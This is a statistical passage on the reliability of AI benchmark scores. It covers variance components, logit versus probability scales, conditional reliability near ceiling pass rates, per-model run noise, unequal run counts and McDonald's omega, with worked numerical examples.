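Let $p_{mi}$ be the probability that model $m$ passes item $i$. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the variance components from these probabilities in two steps. The first step separates chance from everything else. For a given model and item, the score averages $p_{mi}$ and has variance $p_{mi}(1-p_{mi})$. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}(p_{mi})+\mathrm{E}[p_{mi}(1-p_{mi})]$$

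The second step splits the probabilities themselves. With $p_m$ for a model's average over items, $p_i$ for an item's average over models and $\mu$ for the overall average,

$$p_{mi}=\mu+(p_m-\mu)+(p_i-\mu)+(p_{mi}-p_m-p_i+\mu)$$

The three terms in brackets are uncorrelated, so their variances add. They are the model, item and model × item components. A score that is always 0 or 1 has a total variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which gives

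$$\mu(1-\mu)=\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{mi}+\mathrm{E}[p_{mi}(1-p_{mi})]$$

An invented case with two models and two items shows the arithmetic:

| | Hard item | Easy item | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| Stronger model | 88% | 98% | 93% |
| Mean | 69% | 93% | 81% |

If these are the only models and items of interest, the model and item components are each $0.12^2=0.0144$. Every cell differs by 0.07 from the value expected from its row and column means, so the interaction component is $0.07^2=0.0049$. The run variances of the four cells average 0.1202. These four components sum to 0.1539, which equals $0.81\times0.19$.

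The total variance of pass/fail scores depends only on their average. If the models became less noisy while still averaging 81%, the variance from differences between models, items or their combinations would have to grow.

### Probability scale and logit scale

In this example the stronger model leads by 38 points on the hard item and 10 points on the easy one, and the analysis counts that discrepancy as model × item interaction. The interaction almost disappears on the logit scale, which replaces each probability $p$ with $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because the stronger model leads by about 2 units on both items. An interaction on the probability scale can therefore be an artefact of the limits at 0% and 100%.

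D-study formulas work directly on the probability scale because they give the variance of an average of passes and failures, which is what a benchmark score is. An average of logits is a different quantity, so an evaluator who prefers a logit model can plan by using it to simulate pass/fail results for the proposed design and measuring how much the simulated scores vary.

Messing analysed the AI judges' safety verdicts on both scales. The judges called 94% of the answers safe. The table's figures are shares of the variance in single verdicts, so they differ from the earlier figures, which are shares of the error in an average score.

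| Component | Probability scale | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Item within hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard category | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item × prompt | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The 87% share for item × judge variance is hard to interpret as an amount. The residual variance of a logit model is always 3.29, so a residual share of 1.8% implies a total variance of about 180 and an item × judge variance of about 160. The item × judge standard deviation is therefore nearly 13 logits, while a pass rate of 99.9% is only 6.9 logits from 50%. This means that each judge almost always gives the same verdict on a given answer, and that the judges contradict one another on a few answers. The data can hardly determine how extreme the underlying probabilities are, because Messing has 120 verdicts for each pairing of an answer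 with a judge, and 120 identical verdicts are almost equally likely whether the true rate is 99.99% or 99.9999%.

In the safety data, the largest component stays the largest when the scale changes, but the residual falls from second place to near the bottom, contrary to Messing's conclusion that the ranking of the components is preserved. In Messing's other two-outcome data set, where judges chose between pairs of answers, the residual falls from first place (39.8%) to third (19.1%), while the item × judge share stays at about 38%. On both scales, the judges in the safety data disagree mainly about particular answers, and the wording of the prompt matters little.

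Messing predicts that doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 38.7%, but warns that predicted gains from a design change do not transfer to data with a different share of safe answers. Messing also considers the probability-scale model adequate for averages between 30% and 70%, and did not simulate averages above 90%. The safety data fall outside both the 30% to 70% range and the simulated range.

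### Reliability near the ceiling

As the pass rate $p$ approaches 100%, run noise in percentage points vanishes, but the differences between models shrink faster, so a given difference in ability becomes harder to detect. A small difference of $d$ logits in ability changes the pass rate by about $d\,p(1-p)$, while the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

The table compares two models that are one logit apart, with one run on each of 200 equally difficult items.

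| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Conditional reliability at weaker model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | .98 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | .97 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | .89 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | .49 |

*Conditional reliability*, in the last column, is the reliability of the measurement at one level of ability. Stanford AIMS Lab defines it as

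$$\rho(\theta)=1-\frac{1}{I(\theta)\,\sigma^2_\theta},\qquad I(\theta)=\sum_i p_i(\theta)\,(1-p_i(\theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability in logits, $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the variance of ability across models, and $p_i(\theta)$ is the chance that a model of that ability passes item $i$. The sum $I(\theta)$ is the *information* in the test, and $1/I(\theta)$ is the squared standard error of the estimated ability. Items that every strong model passes add almost nothing to the sum.

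The table assumes that abilities have a standard deviation of one logit. If the typical model passes 80% of the items, the reliability averaged over all models is about .95. A developer could reasonably quote that figure, but it would be misleading for a new model that passes 99% of the items, for which the reliability is .49.

Restriction of range lowers the reliability further when only the strongest models are compared. If the standard deviation among the leading models is only half a logit, the reliability at a pass rate of 95% falls from .89 to .58. At a pass rate of 99% it is negative, which means the squared standard error exceeds the variance between the leading models.

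Stanford AIMS Lab proposes choosing items whose difficulty matches the models of interest. Eight items that a model passes half the time contain as much information about its ability as 200 items that it passes 99% of the time. Eight items are still too few to rank models, because this comparison includes only the chance variation in passes and failures. With so few items, the model × item interaction would dominate the error.

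### Models with their own run noise

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different run noise. A model that always passes half the items and always fails the rest has none, while one that passes every item half the time has the maximum. The repeated runs of 99 programming problems by Zhou and colleagues include a real pair of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model | Accuracy | Run variance | 95% interval |
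|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 0.064 to 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.022 to 0.057 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.023 |

The results are for the detailed prompt. The gap between the first two models was even wider with the minimal prompt (0.071 against 0.021).

*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that run variance on MT-Bench falls as models become more capable, and attributes this to stronger models giving more deterministic outputs. The programming results do not follow this pattern, since the two least accurate models, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Turbo, had the lowest run variances. Strong models may also vary less on MT-Bench because their scores cluster near the top of its 1–10 scale.

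If every model has the same number of runs, pooling the run variance across models gives the correct average error for the group, and therefore the correct $E\rho^2$. But it gives the wrong error for individual models. The average run variance across the 16 models is 0.050, which implies a standard deviation of 2.2 points for one pass over the 99 problems. The models' own variances imply 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.1 for Qwen-Turbo.

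For a comparison of models A and B, the evaluator can replace the pooled value with the two models' own run variances $v_A$ and $v_B$. With the same design for both, the run noise in the difference between their scores has variance

$$\frac{v_A+v_B}{n_i n_r}$$

This needs no new theory, and Zhou and colleagues already estimate each model separately, but the estimates can be imprecise. Few problems gave mixed results for Qwen-Turbo, so the upper end of the interval for its run variance is more than ten times the lower end. In simulations based on that model, nominal 95% intervals for its score on the fixed problems contained the true value only 91.3% of the time.

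Using another model's variance components is even riskier. Messing simulated D-studies that applied components from a low-noise model to a high-noise one, and the predictions were off by 55% to 59%. Applying the high-noise model's components to the low-noise one gave errors of 127% to 154%. But the improvement predicted to be most effective was the wrong one in only 9% to 13% of cases. Another model's components are therefore more useful for choosing a design than for calculating error bars.

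### Letting the noise vary in the model

EEG researchers have a method between one pooled variance and a separate estimate for each person. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, combine generalizability theory with a *mixed-effects location-scale model*. An ordinary mixed model assumes equal residual variance and, as *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models* (2025) points out, thereby ignores differences between subjects. The location-scale model has one equation for the score and another for the size of the noise:

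$$X_{pi}=\mu+\nu_p+\nu_i+\nu_{pi},\qquad \ln\sigma^2_{pi}=\alpha+\delta_p+\delta_i$$

The first equation is the standard persons-by-items model. In the second, $\sigma^2_{pi}$ is the variance of the residual $\nu_{pi}$, $\alpha$ sets the typical size of that variance, $\delta_p$ is positive for an unusually noisy person, and $\delta_i$ is positive for an unusually noisy item. The logarithm keeps every variance positive. If all the $\delta$ terms are zero, the model reduces to the standard one. Researchers can also add predictors such as time to the second equation, then use the noise for each person or condition to compute a separate reliability coefficient.

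Rast and Clayson tested the method on the error-related negativity, with 9,810 trials from 172 people. Noise grew slightly as the task went on, but it varied much more between people. Someone one standard deviation noisier than average had a noise standard deviation about 30% higher and would need 68% more trials for an equally precise score. The model predicted left-out trials better than one with constant noise, with a total gain in log predictive density of 570.5 (standard error 36.4), or about 6% more probability density per trial.

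The method uses partial pooling, which means it estimates each person's noise partly from the rest of the group's data, so Rast and Clayson warn against treating individual results as precise diagnoses. The model also needs more data than the standard one.

Applying this to AI is still a proposal. For graded scores, such as a judge's mark from 1 to 10, the evaluator could replace persons with models and let the noise depend on the model, the item and settings such as temperature. Partial pooling would help with cases like Qwen-Turbo, though ten models would allow only a rough estimate of how much noise varies between models.

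Pass/fail scores need a different version because the pass rate on an item determines the run-to-run noise, leaving no separate variance to estimate. The evaluator could use a logit model in which the spread of the model × item effects differs between AI models. A model with a wide spread consistently passes or consistently fails most items, so its run-to-run noise is low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a wider spread than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their accuracies are almost equal.

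No one appears to have tried a full location-scale analysis of AI benchmark scores. Messing comes closest, with a version of the model that has a separate residual variance for each temperature. In simulations, fitting each temperature separately recovered these variances with less than 0.3% bias, but estimating them all in one model with the R package glmmTMB substantially overestimated them. Anyone who adapts the EEG method should therefore test it on simulated AI scores first.

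### Unequal numbers of runs

Models and items can also differ in how many usable runs they have, for example because some runs crashed. The same problem arises with the error-related negativity, a brain response to mistakes, because people make different numbers of mistakes. In *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length*, Ellis, Sijtsma and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate one reliability for the whole group.

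A person with $N$ trials has an error variance of $\sigma^2_e/N$. The group's error variance is the average of this across people, $\sigma^2_e\,\mathrm{E}(1/N)$, which equals $\sigma^2_e/H$, where $H$ is the harmonic mean of the trial counts. The ordinary mean gives too little weight to people with few trials. In the flanker data of Ellis and colleagues, the person variance was 30.6 and $\sigma^2_e$ was 152.0. Reliability is .81 when calculated with the ordinary mean of 21 trials and .67 with the harmonic mean of 10.

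Ellis and colleagues also give a method that doesn't assume trials are interchangeable. It groups people with equal or similar trial counts, computes Cronbach's alpha in each group and averages the error variances rather than the coefficients. The resulting reliability estimate was .66. This method is impractical for ten models, since each group would contain only one or two.

The harmonic mean can also be used for runs. Suppose an evaluator plans five runs on each of 200 items, but half the items get only one completed run. The ordinary mean is 3 runs per item and the harmonic mean is 1.67. If the run variance is 0.070 on every item, the standard deviation of the model's score is 1.4 points, which the ordinary mean would understate as 1.1.

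This calculation requires the evaluator to average the runs of each item first and then average the items. Pooling all the runs can badly distort the score itself when some items have more runs than others. If half of the items have five runs each and the model passes them 90% of the time, and the other half have one run each and it passes them 30% of the time, its average over items is 60%. The pooled average is 80%, because the easier items supply five sixths of the runs.

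Ellis and colleagues assume that the errors have the same mean and variance however many trials a person has. AI runs can easily violate this, since agents may crash most often on the tasks where their results are least consistent. The evaluator can then use each item's own run variance $v_i$ and number of runs $r_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n_i^2}\sum_i\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

However, $v_i$ can't be estimated for an item with only one finished run, so some pooling across items is unavoidable. No version of the formula corrects the bias from unrecorded failures to solve a task. As with location-scale models, the evidence for the harmonic mean comes from EEG, and its use for AI runs seems to be untested. Messing's simulations also leave out designs with missing cells.

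### Items that separate models unequally

Benchmark items also differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this with a *factor model*, in which the score of model $m$ on item $i$ is

$$X_{mi}=\nu_i+\lambda_i\theta_m+\varepsilon_{mi}$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ says how strongly the item responds to ability, and $\psi_i$ is the variance of the error $\varepsilon_{mi}$. For pass/fail items the equation is only an approximation. Adding up the items gives the reliability of the total score, McDonald's *omega*:

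$$\omega=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2\sigma^2_\theta}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2\sigma^2_\theta+\sum_i\psi_i}$$

Cronbach's alpha, which equals $E\rho^2$ in the one-facet design, matches omega only if all loadings are equal. Otherwise it is too low, because it treats the effect of unequal loadings as error, even though an item with a high loading widens the gaps between models without changing their order.

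The Stanford AIMS Lab prefers omega for AI benchmarks because a few items often account for most of the separation between the best models. Omega and alpha can differ greatly in a short test. Suppose two of ten items have a loading of 2 and the other eight have a loading of 0.1, with ability and error variances of 1. Omega is then .70 and alpha is .50. With 200 items in the same proportions, the values are .98 and .97, so the choice hardly matters for a long benchmark.

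Omega describes the reliability of the total score but does not improve it. In the ten-item example, the two good items alone would have a reliability of .89, because the other eight add mostly noise. Dropping weak items can therefore raise reliability, but the evaluator should choose which to drop using one set of models and check the result on another. Estimating a separate loading for every item takes many more models than most evaluations include.
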